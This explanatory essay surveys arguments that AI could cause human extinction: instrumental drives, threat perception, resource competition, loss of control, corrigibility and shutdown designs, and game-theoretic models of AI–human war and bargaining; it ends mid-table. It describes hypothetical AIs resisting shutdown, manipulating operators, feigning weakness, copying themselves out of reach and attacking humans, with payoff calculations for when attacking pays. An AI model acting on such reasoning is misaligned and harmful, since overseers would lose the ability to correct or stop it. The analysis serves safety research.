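# Why AI might cause human extinction: fear of humans, competition for resources and uncontrolled development

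## What the three explanations claim

Some people take seriously the possibility that AI systems, or a world that has come to depend on them, could cause human extinction. They usually give one of three explanations for how this could happen.

In the first explanation, an AI treats people as a danger to itself. For example, a company puts a capable system in charge of a long project, and its engineers later decide to shut it down. The system disables the engineers because it cannot finish the project if it is off. It might then apply the same reasoning to anyone else who could stop it. In the second explanation, AI uses up what people need to live. AI-run factories and power plants multiply until their heat and pollution ruin the climate that crops depend on, and people die although no system set out to harm them. In the third explanation, people lose control of an AI. A developer releases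 a system that copies itself from computer to computer and improves as it goes, and nobody can stop it. The main difference from the other two explanations is that this example does not specify what the system then does to people.

These ideas are older than modern AI. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted the supremacy of machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to *The Press* in Christchurch, New Zealand. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wondered about keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", as Wilks (2019) recounts in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* The mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and thought the result could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race" in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent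 Machine* (1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote about the danger in *Wired* magazine in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about it, *Superintelligence* (2014).

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone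 could sign it while believing any of the three explanations. The signatures are evidence that many experts worry about extinction, but they don't show why.

### Extinction, mass death and disempowerment

Extinction means the death of every human being. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the same strict definition, so a catastrophe that kills billions is not extinction if anyone survives. Mass death means an enormous number of deaths, but with survivors. Disempowerment means humanity's permanent loss of influence over its own future, with or without deaths.

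In 2022, researchers took an AI system built to find medicines and had it propose thousands of potential chemical warfare agents instead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as an example of how easily someone could misuse such tools. It is fair evidence that AI could help a malicious group kill a large number of people, but weak evidence that it could cause extinction, because people live scattered across the planet and some of them depend very little on modern infrastructure. An argument for extinction therefore has to explain how the harm would reach the most isolated communities and why nobody there would manage to adapt.

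Sienicki and Sienicki write the missing step as a conditional probability. Let *F* be some hazardous process involving AI, and let *Q* be the probability that humanity avoids extinction if *F* happens. The probability of extinction given *F* is then 1 − *Q*. Suppose, for illustration, that *F* has a one-in-ten chance of happening and *Q* is 99%. The chance of extinction by that route is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. If a new study led everyone to think *F* was five times as likely, that chance would rise to only one in 200, and the study would provide no evidence about *Q*.

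Butler's letter describes disempowerment without mass death. He expected people to become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and thought they would probably be better off, though he also proposed destroying every machine immediately, while there was time. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. That reason would no longer hold if the dependence ended, and Butler allowed that machines might one day reproduce without help. Evidence that people are handing more and more decisions to AI is therefore relevant to disempowerment, but whether anyone dies as a result depends on other facts, including whether the machines still need human labor.

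The inference can also fail in the other direction. Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined robot industries competing with one another for matter, energy and space in a completely free market. Prices rise until humans can't afford the necessities of life and disappear, without any machine seizing a government. Moravec thought governments could use taxes to support people on the proceeds of robot labor, perhaps for a long while. But if his mechanism is sound, showing that AI systems have no tendency to seize power would not rule out extinction.

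Much of the literature blurs these outcomes. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics and proponents alike switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" risk without saying whether the terms mean different things. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential risk" to cover extinction, the permanent collapse of civilization and irreversible dystopias. Swoboda and colleagues would reserve the term for extinction because most of the AI debate is about extinction, while Sienicki and Sienicki prefer the broad sense and count irreversible collapse as a separate endpoint. Two figures for "existential risk" may therefore refer to different outcomes, and they are comparable only if their definitions match.

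### Why many different goals could lead to the same behavior

A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from what its developers intended. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of specifying aims correctly with the story of King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a sufficiently intelligent system would not necessarily notice such a mistake and drop the aim. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He defines intelligence fairly narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could be very skilled in this sense and have no goal except calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom adds that even if there are moral truths that any fully rational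 being would act on, a system might be very good at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it doesn't establish how likely developers are to build a dangerous one. Bostrom suspected that simple goals, like calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to build in than humane ones. That guess predates today's language models, which learn a good deal about human values from vast amounts of human writing, though they may not adopt those values.

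The next step depends on the difference between final and instrumental goals. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Few people care about filing for its own sake, but people with very different ambitions do it because failing to would cause trouble that interferes with their other goals.

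Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would share instrumental goals in much this way. Omohundro's favorite example was a chess-playing robot, chosen because nobody thinks of chess as dangerous. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro starts from a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so actions that let this happen score very badly against its goal, and a capable enough robot will act to prevent it.

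Suppose the robot expects to play *V* games if it keeps running and none once someone unplugs it, and the probability of unplugging is *p*. It can then expect (1 − *p*)*V* games, so any action that removes the danger and uses up fewer than *pV* games leaves it better off. This calculation doesn't involve fear or consciousness. The argument is worrying because the calculation also leaves out the welfare of the person standing next to the plug, unless someone has made that welfare part of the goal. Killing is not necessarily the action the robot would choose, however. If making a spare copy of itself or persuading its owner to leave it running lowers *p* just as much and uses up fewer games, the robot does better by doing that.

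"Self-preservation" is a slightly misleading name for this goal. Software is easy to copy, so the survival of one particular machine may matter little. Bostrom thinks preserving the goal itself is more basic. If developers retrain a system to do something else, it will no longer work toward its present goal, so retraining is about as bad as unplugging by the standard of that goal. Threat perception therefore covers more than shutdown. It is an AI's assessment that humans could stop it, alter it or build a rival to it, and the term implies no emotion.

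Resources follow the same pattern because, as Omohundro argues, having more space, time, free energy and matter helps with almost any goal. Even a system with a modest goal might keep acquiring them. Bostrom describes a system whose only task is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring equipment to recheck the count, as long as no other action scored higher and getting the equipment didn't require giving up anything it valued. Later researchers have turned parts of the resource argument into theorems, but most people have the informal version in mind.

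Bostrom concludes that a system with a goal like calculating the digits of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats. A footnote applies both points to people: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." That sentence contains the first two explanations for extinction, fear of humans and competition for resources. Bostrom is more confident that people are resources than that they are threats. Whether people threaten an AI depends on their relative power, but human bodies, and the land and energy that keep people alive, are useful to it however weak people become.

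Omohundro and Bostrom were more careful with the argument than some of the people who repeat it. Omohundro calls these drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for designers to counteract them. Bostrom's version requires a goal that extends some way into the future, so a system that aims only to answer the current question has much less reason to protect itself. He also says that a system may not find resources worth gathering if it lacks technology that makes gathering them easy, and that the presence of other powerful AI systems complicates the analysis in ways he did not claim to understand. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude cautiously that resources and continued operation *could* acquire instrumental value, depending on the system and its constraints, but that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

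They say more firmly that dangerous behavior does not imply malevolent intent. They think asking whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question, because it draws attention to feelings rather than to what a system aims at, what it can do and who can interrupt it. But a system that doesn't hate people could still be dangerous. Bostrom points out that a system trying to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people while that produces more digits, and stop as soon as it expects to produce more by destroying them.

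Bostrom's argument is mostly about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system would be more likely than a less intelligent one to recognize its instrumental reasons, and far better able to act on them. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, less capable systems can still be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

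### Reasons to harm and failures of control

Threat perception and resource competition can be called drivers because each gives an AI a reason to act in ways that kill people, whether the deaths are a means to an end or a side effect. Uncontrolled development, the growth of AI capability faster than people's ability to understand, direct or stop it, is mainly an enabling condition. It lets a driver take effect but gives no system a reason to hurt anyone. An AI that nobody can stop kills no one if its activities happen to be harmless, and a developer can still fix an AI that has every reason to disable its operators but no means of doing so.

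Most full-length arguments for extinction need to explain both why AI would come into conflict with people and why people would lose. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the standard argument this way: People cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI. The AI adopts instrumental goals, including its own preservation, and improves itself until it is far more intelligent than any human. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists. They never regain control, because it can anticipate and counter what they do. The instrumental goals explain the conflict, and the rapid self-improvement explains why people lose it. An objection to either part damages the argument, but each part needs its own objection, since showing that AI will improve slowly doesn't show that its aims will be harmless.

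A failure of control also matters where no AI has any reason to harm people. Swoboda and colleagues describe a separate route to extinction through accidents and misuse, in which either a person intends the harm or nobody does. People can also lose control without any machine resisting them. Joy's essay reprints a passage on this by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose crimes Joy condemns but whose reasoning he felt he had to confront. Kaczynski describes people letting machines make more of their decisions because the machines decide better, until society is so complicated that turning them off, though still possible, "would amount to suicide".

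Sienicki and Sienicki describe the condition as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), the difference at time *t* between AI systems' ability to cause serious consequences and the ability of people and institutions to monitor, restrain and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand and nobody can calculate with it. It does help to distinguish a widening gap from an unsafe one, which are easy to confuse. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, but existing safeguards may still be sufficient, and a gap that has not changed for years may have been unsafe all along.

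The distinction between a driver and an enabling condition is not perfectly clear. Joy's greatest concern about robots was that they might copy themselves, since "one bot can become many". Copies need material and power, so a population of machines that nobody can stop could compete with humans for resources simply by growing. The loss of control would then have created the driver as well as letting it take effect.

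## Why an AI might treat humans as a danger

People could shut down a capable AI, change its goals, or build a rival to it, and the AI would have reason to prevent each of these.

The first two would interfere with an AI's task, just as unplugging or retraining Omohundro's robot would stop it from playing chess. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the example, in which a machine disables its off switch because it has to fetch coffee.

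People can only shut down or retrain an AI if they have access to it. Once it has copied itself onto machines that nobody can find, neither is much of a threat to it. But people could still build a second AI without having access to the first.

### The rival argument

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He made this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post about why a superintelligence that was completely indifferent to people would kill them. His first reason was that it could use the energy and matter they depend on. He thought his second reason would apply even if the first did not.

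People who have built one superintelligence can evidently build another. They might have no chance against the first one by themselves, but the second could be about as capable and have different goals. Soares asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" and considers two peaceful ways for the first AI to protect itself. It could make everything it builds robust against whatever people might produce next, or it could monitor everyone closely enough to stop every attempt, while people tried to evade the monitoring. He thinks killing people would be easier than either.

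MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) also argues that even if people could threaten a superintelligence in no other way, they could build a second one with different goals, and that an AI with an easy way to eliminate all rivals permanently would probably use it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025) reports that Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky make the same point in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and mentions that surviving humans might set off nuclear weapons or build another superintelligence.

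On this argument, an AI has a reason to prevent people from building a rival, but it's less clear that it has a reason to kill everyone. Building a superintelligence takes advanced chips, a lot of electricity and skilled engineers. Most people couldn't contribute to it, and isolated communities with little modern technology certainly couldn't. Destroying the chip factories and large data centers would probably remove the danger for years.

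MIRI's own policy proposals suggest another alternative. MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence by tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. It admits that this is a lot to ask. But if governments could do it without killing anyone, a superintelligence presumably could too.

Soares could reply that survivors might rebuild the factories in a few centuries, and that monitoring has to work every time. That would matter to an AI that had plans for the very distant future and would not accept even a small risk to them. An AI whose task ends next year would only need to disable the data centers. The rival argument therefore supports a prediction of extinction, rather than mass death or disempowerment, only for an AI with very long-term aims.

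### When an attack would be worthwhile

A small model shows how the decision depends on the strength of both sides. Suppose an AI values finishing its task at 1 and failing at 0. If it leaves people alone, they stop it with probability *q*, so it can expect 1 − *q*. If it attacks them, the attack succeeds with probability *s* and uses up a share *c* of the task's value. A failed attack leaves it with nothing. An attack is then worth *s*(1 − *c*), and the AI attacks only if

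*s*(1 − *c*) > 1 − *q*.

| Situation | *q* | *s* | *c* | Value of leaving people alone | Value of attacking | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are a real obstacle, and the AI can beat them | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.9801 | Yes |
| People are a real obstacle, and the AI might well lose | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.495 | No |
| People are nearly powerless | one in a billion | 1 | one in a million | 0.999999999 | 0.999999 | No |

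In the first situation, the AI does better by attacking if its chance of success is above about 81%. In the last, it is certain to win, but attacking would lose a thousand times more value than it would protect. It would attack only if doing so lost less than one billionth of the task's value. A chance of failure would count against attacking in the same way, so even an attack that otherwise lost nothing would be a mistake if it had a one-in-a-million chance of failing.

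Threat perception therefore leads to an attack only when people are strong enough to threaten the AI but weak enough for it to defeat. One would ordinarily expect *q* to fall toward zero as an AI becomes more powerful, but Soares's argument is a reason to think it might not, since people could make up for their own weakness by building something much stronger than themselves.

The model is very simple and leaves out bargaining and the possibility that people strike first. It also assumes that the AI places no value on human lives. "Success" means only that people can no longer stop the AI. The AI could achieve that by seizing the world's computers and power stations, which would disempower people rather than make them extinct.

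### The cost of guarding against people

The model also gives the AI only two options, although the AI could use some of its resources to guard against people. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this in the comments on Soares's post. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion.

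If we take those figures as upper limits, an AI that guards against people can expect to lose only slightly more than a billionth of its task's value. Even an attack that was certain to succeed would be worthwhile only if it used up less than that. Christiano concluded that the AI's choice would depend on whether it cared at all about people surviving, since a tiny preference either way would outweigh what it gained by killing them.

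Another participant in the thread responded to Soares's claim that monitoring humans is harder than killing them by imagining several superintelligent AI police officers for every living person. The commenter said that running them would take little energy compared with what human bodies use.

A rough calculation suggests that this is right for some AIs but doubtful for others. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 billion watts. Suppose the police use the same amount. An AI that had harnessed the sun's entire output of nearly 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts would use about two parts in a million billion of it on police, which is far below Christiano's trillionth. But the world economy currently runs on about 20 trillion watts, and an AI with only that much would use about 4% of it on police. If energy is a fair measure of the task's value, guarding would be worth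 0.96 to that AI, slightly less than the 0.9801 from attacking in the first row of the table.

Very few people could build a superintelligence, so an AI in that position wouldn't need to watch everybody, and 4% is probably much too high. Still, the calculation shows that Christiano's objection is strongest against an AI that is already far more powerful than humanity. He made a similar point, saying that killing most people could be the easiest way for a relatively weak AI to win a conflict. It might do so to carry out threats meant to make people back down, or because it had no other way to be sure they were harmless.

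This means that fear of humans would lead to extinction only under fairly narrow conditions. A weak AI has the most reason to fear people but would struggle to kill them all, while a very strong AI could kill everyone but has little to fear. Extinction seems to require an AI that can kill everyone but can't yet easily protect itself from them. It might not stay in that position for long, but a single decision to kill everyone could be enough.

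In his reply to Christiano, Soares did not offer his own estimate of the resources that guarding would take. He said he hadn't thought much about these questions and that the post was meant to collect basic points. He also said he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, without a drawn-out fight over resources. That expectation fits poorly with his argument about rival AIs. If the first superintelligence pulls ahead quickly, any rival that people build later will start far behind it and should be easier to guard against.

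He also stressed that the post was about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He thought that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected it to replace humans with a version it liked better, which he wouldn't count as survival. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what an AI would value once people no longer pose much of a threat, and less about the resources needed to guard against them.

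### The objection that AI has no drive to survive

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects an earlier step in the argument. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that AI, which did not evolve, has no such instinct unless someone builds it in. On this view, people who expect an AI to fear its operators are mistakenly attributing an animal instinct to it.

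MIRI agrees that AI needn't have an instinct of this kind, but thinks this makes no difference. Its example is Stockfish, a leading chess program, which captures pieces because doing so helps it win, not because it hates its opponent, and changes its plans whenever the opponent gets in the way. An AI that pursued a real-world goal as persistently would treat an attempted shutdown as another obstacle. Like Russell's coffee machine, it would protect itself in order to complete its task.

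This answers LeCun's point about instinct, but it assumes that advanced AI will pursue goals persistently. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that a sentient AI intent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether we should reason about AI as if it had agency and preferences. MIRI answers that companies want AI to complete long and difficult projects, and a system can't do this reliably if it gives up at the first obstacle. That seems right, but a system can be persistent about technical obstacles and still stop when its operator tells it to.

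The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an AI may have many goals, and that self-preservation can help with one of them and conflict with the rest. An AI that wants to fetch coffee and also wants to respect its owner's wishes has a reason to avoid shutdown and a reason to accept it. We can't tell which reason will prevail without knowing how much weight the AI gives each goal.

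Thorstad adds that the argument has to cover cases where the AI's actions would cause an existential catastrophe, which would make many goals harder to achieve. An AI that runs a hospital, for instance, can't treat patients who have died. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the AI places no value on human welfare, or that its other goals can often outweigh it. MIRI does believe something like this, because it doubts that current training methods can reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend. But that is a separate claim about training, which doesn't follow from the observation that a machine can't fetch coffee while it is off. Shutdown experiments on current models bear on both questions, although Thorstad notes that the most comprehensive study so far didn't involve a task in which the models would cause significant harm.

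### Designing an AI that accepts shutdown

If an AI's goals lead it to preserve itself, developers might be able to choose goals that don't. Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). As Thorstad summarizes their definition, a corrigible AI tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

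*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains why the obvious ways to make an AI accept shutdown fail. Suppose developers want an AI to maximize one score, for doing its normal task, until someone presses a button, and then to maximize another, for shutting down with few side effects. Even if they write code to switch the scores, the AI is still maximizing the first one until someone presses the button. Switching would lower that score, so the AI has a reason to keep people from pressing the button or to delete the code.

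A better attempt gives the AI one combined score, which equals *U*<sub>1</sub> if nobody has pressed the button and *U*<sub>2</sub> if somebody has. The AI now has no reason to delete the code, but it does have a reason to influence the person at the button. If it expects a score of 0.9 from its task and 0.5 from shutting down, it does better by preventing the press. If it expects only 0.3 from its task, it does better by frightening the person into pressing.

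The developers might then adjust the scores so that the AI expects 0.9 whether or not the button is pressed. But after a setback the task might be worth only 0.6, and the AI would again have a reason to get someone to press the button. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a further proposal that amounts to making the AI believe nobody can ever press it. Such an AI would have a strange incentive to terrify its users after every setback, because if setbacks always led to a press, and presses were impossible, it would conclude that setbacks were impossible too. MIRI held workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including a gold medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody found a good solution.

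The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers a narrower version in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He wants an AI that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an AI that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably act to prevent one, and an AI with the opposite preference will act to cause one. One assumption is that the AI cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad notes that some natural responses involve rejecting this assumption. He compares the AI to his dog, whose general preferences don't determine what it prefers when he makes a request. The dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when he asks.

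Thornley's own response is to design AI with incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes the AI neither prefers one nor rates them as equal. For example, a factory robot might prefer making 11 parts by noon to making 10, and 21 parts by evening to 20, but have no preference between shutting down at noon and shutting down in the evening. If it rated those two outcomes as equal, adding one part to either would make it prefer that one, which is what goes wrong when developers adjust the scores. With a missing preference, the extra part doesn't create a preference. The robot also has a reason not to resist shutdown, because resisting would take time it could spend making parts. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences. It models shutdown as a game in which a robot learns from a human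 both which actions the human prefers and whether the human wants it off.

Developers would still have to train a powerful AI to have such preferences, and a proof about an ideal agent doesn't show how to do that. Thorstad also concludes that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, which competing companies might not accept. The design also does little to address the rival argument. A second AI that took the factory's materials would reduce the number of parts made by noon and by evening, so the robot would have a reason to prevent people from building one even if it never resisted its own shutdown.

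In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown the AI's goal. Developers lock the shutdown button in a safe with cryptographic codes and offer the AI access to it in exchange for completing tasks. An AI that can't hack has to complete the tasks. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and turns itself off without hurting anyone. Conitzer develops the idea by placing the button between two layers of containment. Any dangerous ability would let the AI escape the inner layer, while the outer layer is as strong as possible. For example, visiting a certain website could open the inner layer, so an AI with unrestricted internet access could immediately shut itself down.

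*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects that an AI of this kind is fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts down when it should be working. The safe and the inner layer are meant to deal with this by making shutdown difficult, but they bring back some of the original danger, because an AI that wants to shut down and can't might acquire power to do so. Conitzer also worries that it could first create other AI systems to make sure it really had shut down, or choose a method that destroys much else too.

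Developers also have to anticipate every dangerous ability and, for each one, give the AI a way to shut itself down. When it does shut itself down, they may be tempted to strengthen the inner layer and turn the AI back on, and doing this repeatedly makes the safeguard worthless. Conitzer also describes a case in which the safeguard works for years and society comes to depend on the AI, perhaps to survive, before the AI finds a way to turn itself off.

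Max Harms, another researcher at MIRI, would make corrigibility the AI's only goal, so that no other goal could give it a reason to resist correction. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed and asked for collaborators to test the idea.

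## When mutual fear could lead to war

If developers can't build an AI that accepts shutdown, people might still be able to make a deal with it. For example, people could promise not to turn it off, and it could promise to limit the resources it takes. Both sides would avoid a fight that might destroy much of what they want.

Political scientists have studied the same possibility in disputes between countries. War harms even the winner, so two governments should prefer to agree in advance on roughly the settlement they expect a war to produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they sometimes fight instead. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied Fearon's explanation to AI and concluded that there is a significant chance of war between AI and humans.

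### Why a deal should be possible

Suppose an AI and humanity both want resources worth a total of 1. If they fight, the AI wins all the resources with probability *p*, but the AI loses *a* and humans lose *h* from the war itself. The AI can then expect *p* − *a* from fighting, and humans can expect 1 − *p* − *h*. A deal that gives the AI a share *x* is better than war for the AI if *x* is more than *p* − *a*, and for humans if *x* is less than *p* + *h*. Any share between those two numbers is therefore better for both.

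If *p* is 0.4 and each side loses 0.1 from the war's destruction, the AI can expect 0.3 from fighting and humans can expect 0.5. Both sides should prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.3 and 0.5. This range is as wide as the two losses added together, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. Even if the AI didn't mind the destruction at all (*a* = 0), the range would still run from 0.4 to 0.5, because humans would want to avoid it.

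Fearon's result assumes that the two sides can divide whatever they are fighting over, and that neither prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share of the same average size. He thinks both assumptions are reasonable for governments, because they can usually add payments or concessions on other issues, and their leaders rarely want to risk everything on one bet. The second assumption is less safe to make about an AI. Suppose an AI needs 90% of the world's computing power to finish its task and has no use for less. A deal that gave it half would be worthless to it, so it would rather fight for all of it, even with only a 40% chance of winning.

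Apart from cases like that, conflicting goals lead to war only if something prevents the two sides from finding a deal or trusting each other to keep it. Goldstein discusses three such obstacles.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose the AI thinks it would win with probability 0.7, while people think its chance is 0.3. The AI will not accept less than 0.6 of the pot, and people will not give it more than 0.4, so no offer satisfies both. With these costs, bargaining fails whenever the AI's estimate of its chance exceeds people's estimate by more than 0.2.

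Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. There is no obvious way to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and much of the fighting might be over control of computers and information, which has little precedent. People also understand little about how AI systems arrive at their plans. These are mostly reasons for uncertainty, and Goldstein admits that two sides can be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. To explain disagreement, he adds that AI systems may analyze evidence very differently from people, and that people may be overconfident. For example, someone who believes that AI will always be a docile tool will put humanity's chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to bargain.

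But why wouldn't the AI just show people what it can do? Fearon thinks this question is essential, because rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. His answer is that each side has a reason to mislead the other. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50%. Japan had better intelligence and an effective plan of attack, but Russia would have had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining the plan would have helped Russia counter it.

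An AI could be in a similar position. If it proved that it could break into an important computer network, the network's operators would fix the weakness it had used. It might also prefer to look weak, since people are more likely to shut down a system that frightens them. In that case people would underestimate the AI and offer it too little, and the AI would have no safe way to correct them.

### When one side is getting stronger

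A deal can also fail when both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, if those odds are about to change. For example, suppose there are two periods of equal length, each with a pot worth 1. The AI would win a war now with probability 0.2, but in the next period it would win with probability 0.9. The winner of a war now would get both pots, but both sides would lose 0.1 in each period from the fighting.

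If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 in each period, or 1.4 in total. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole pot, which is 1, in this period. In the next period the AI could expect 0.8 from fighting, so it won't settle for less, and people will get at most 0.2. Peace therefore gives them at most 1.2 in total, so they do better by attacking while they are still strong.

A war now would be worth only 0.2 to the AI, so it would promise to be generous later. If people took the whole pot now and half of the next one, they would get 1.5 and the AI would get 0.5, which is better for both than war. But nobody could hold the AI to its promise. Once it was strong enough to get 0.8 by fighting, it would have no reason to accept 0.5. Fearon stresses that a country in people's position attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not necessarily because it expects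 to be attacked.

An AI that understood this would expect people to strike, which would give it a reason to strike first. The problem is worse if striking first gives an advantage. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.55 if it attacked first, but only 0.25 if people did. It would then need at least 0.45 of the pot to hold back, and people would give it no more than 0.35. Fearon doubts that this advantage alone often causes wars between countries, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. It could matter more with an AI, because people might be able to shut it down in minutes if it was unprepared, but perhaps not at all once it had hidden copies of itself.

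The risk of war depends on the size and speed of the shift in power. In the two-period example, attacking makes people better off only if the AI's later chance of winning is above 0.7. Goldstein notes that rational opponents may be able to adjust their bargains to a gradual shift, but that this is much harder with a sudden one. He expects AI capabilities to keep growing, perhaps in jumps, and perhaps faster if AI systems improve themselves.

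Sometimes the deal itself would change the balance of power. An AI that agreed to have an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and so would people who agreed to let an AI improve itself. Goldstein compares these cases to bargaining over the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it, and thinks there is no obvious compromise about self-improvement. That may be too pessimistic. Fearon points out that such problems lead to war only if the smallest possible concession greatly changes the odds. People could give an AI more computing power in small steps and stop if it broke its side of the agreement. An off switch would be harder to divide into steps because it either works or doesn't.

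### Limits that both sides could respect

Goldstein's last problem concerns how a war would be fought once it began. Opponents often limit a war without signing an agreement. The United States and China fought each other in Korea but did not extend the war to each other's territory. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that such limits depend on focal points, which are conspicuous stopping places that each side expects the other to recognize. Examples include a coastline and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons.

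Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Limiting the war is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same, and focal points make that expectation reasonable.

Many of the usual restraints in war depend on the two sides having similar things to lose. A government may spare enemy cities because it wants its own to survive, but an AI might have no cities, and its data centers might be inside human ones. People might then be unable to attack the AI without killing human civilians. An AI might have no civilians either, since any copy of a general-purpose system could join the fighting. Armies also have a reason to treat prisoners well when the enemy holds some of their own soldiers,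 but that reason is weak for an AI that can replace its captured copies.

Language models are trained on many texts about the laws of war, so they would probably recognize these limits. But recognizing a limit doesn't give an AI a reason to respect it if people have nothing comparable to spare in return. The absence of limits matters more for extinction than the other two problems do, because it helps explain why a war that began with a failed negotiation might go on to kill civilians everywhere.

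Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities. Governments could separate civilian AI systems from military ones, or publish a list matching each human city with a cluster of computers that they would destroy in retaliation. They could also give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that the two sides had a border to fight over. The list would only deter an AI that couldn't move its important work elsewhere. A territory would give AI systems resources and a base, which might cause the shift in power that makes people want to attack.

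### Contracts and property for AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a legal way to make peace more attractive. It begins with the fact that the law treats AI systems as property. A company may delete or retrain an AI whenever it likes, and courts and police will back the company. The company also gets most of the benefit from replacing a misaligned system with a better one, while everyone shares the risk that the system will fight back.

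They represent the situation as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. An attack by humans could mean shutting down the AI, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by the AI means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. The numbers show how much each side gets.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
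| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

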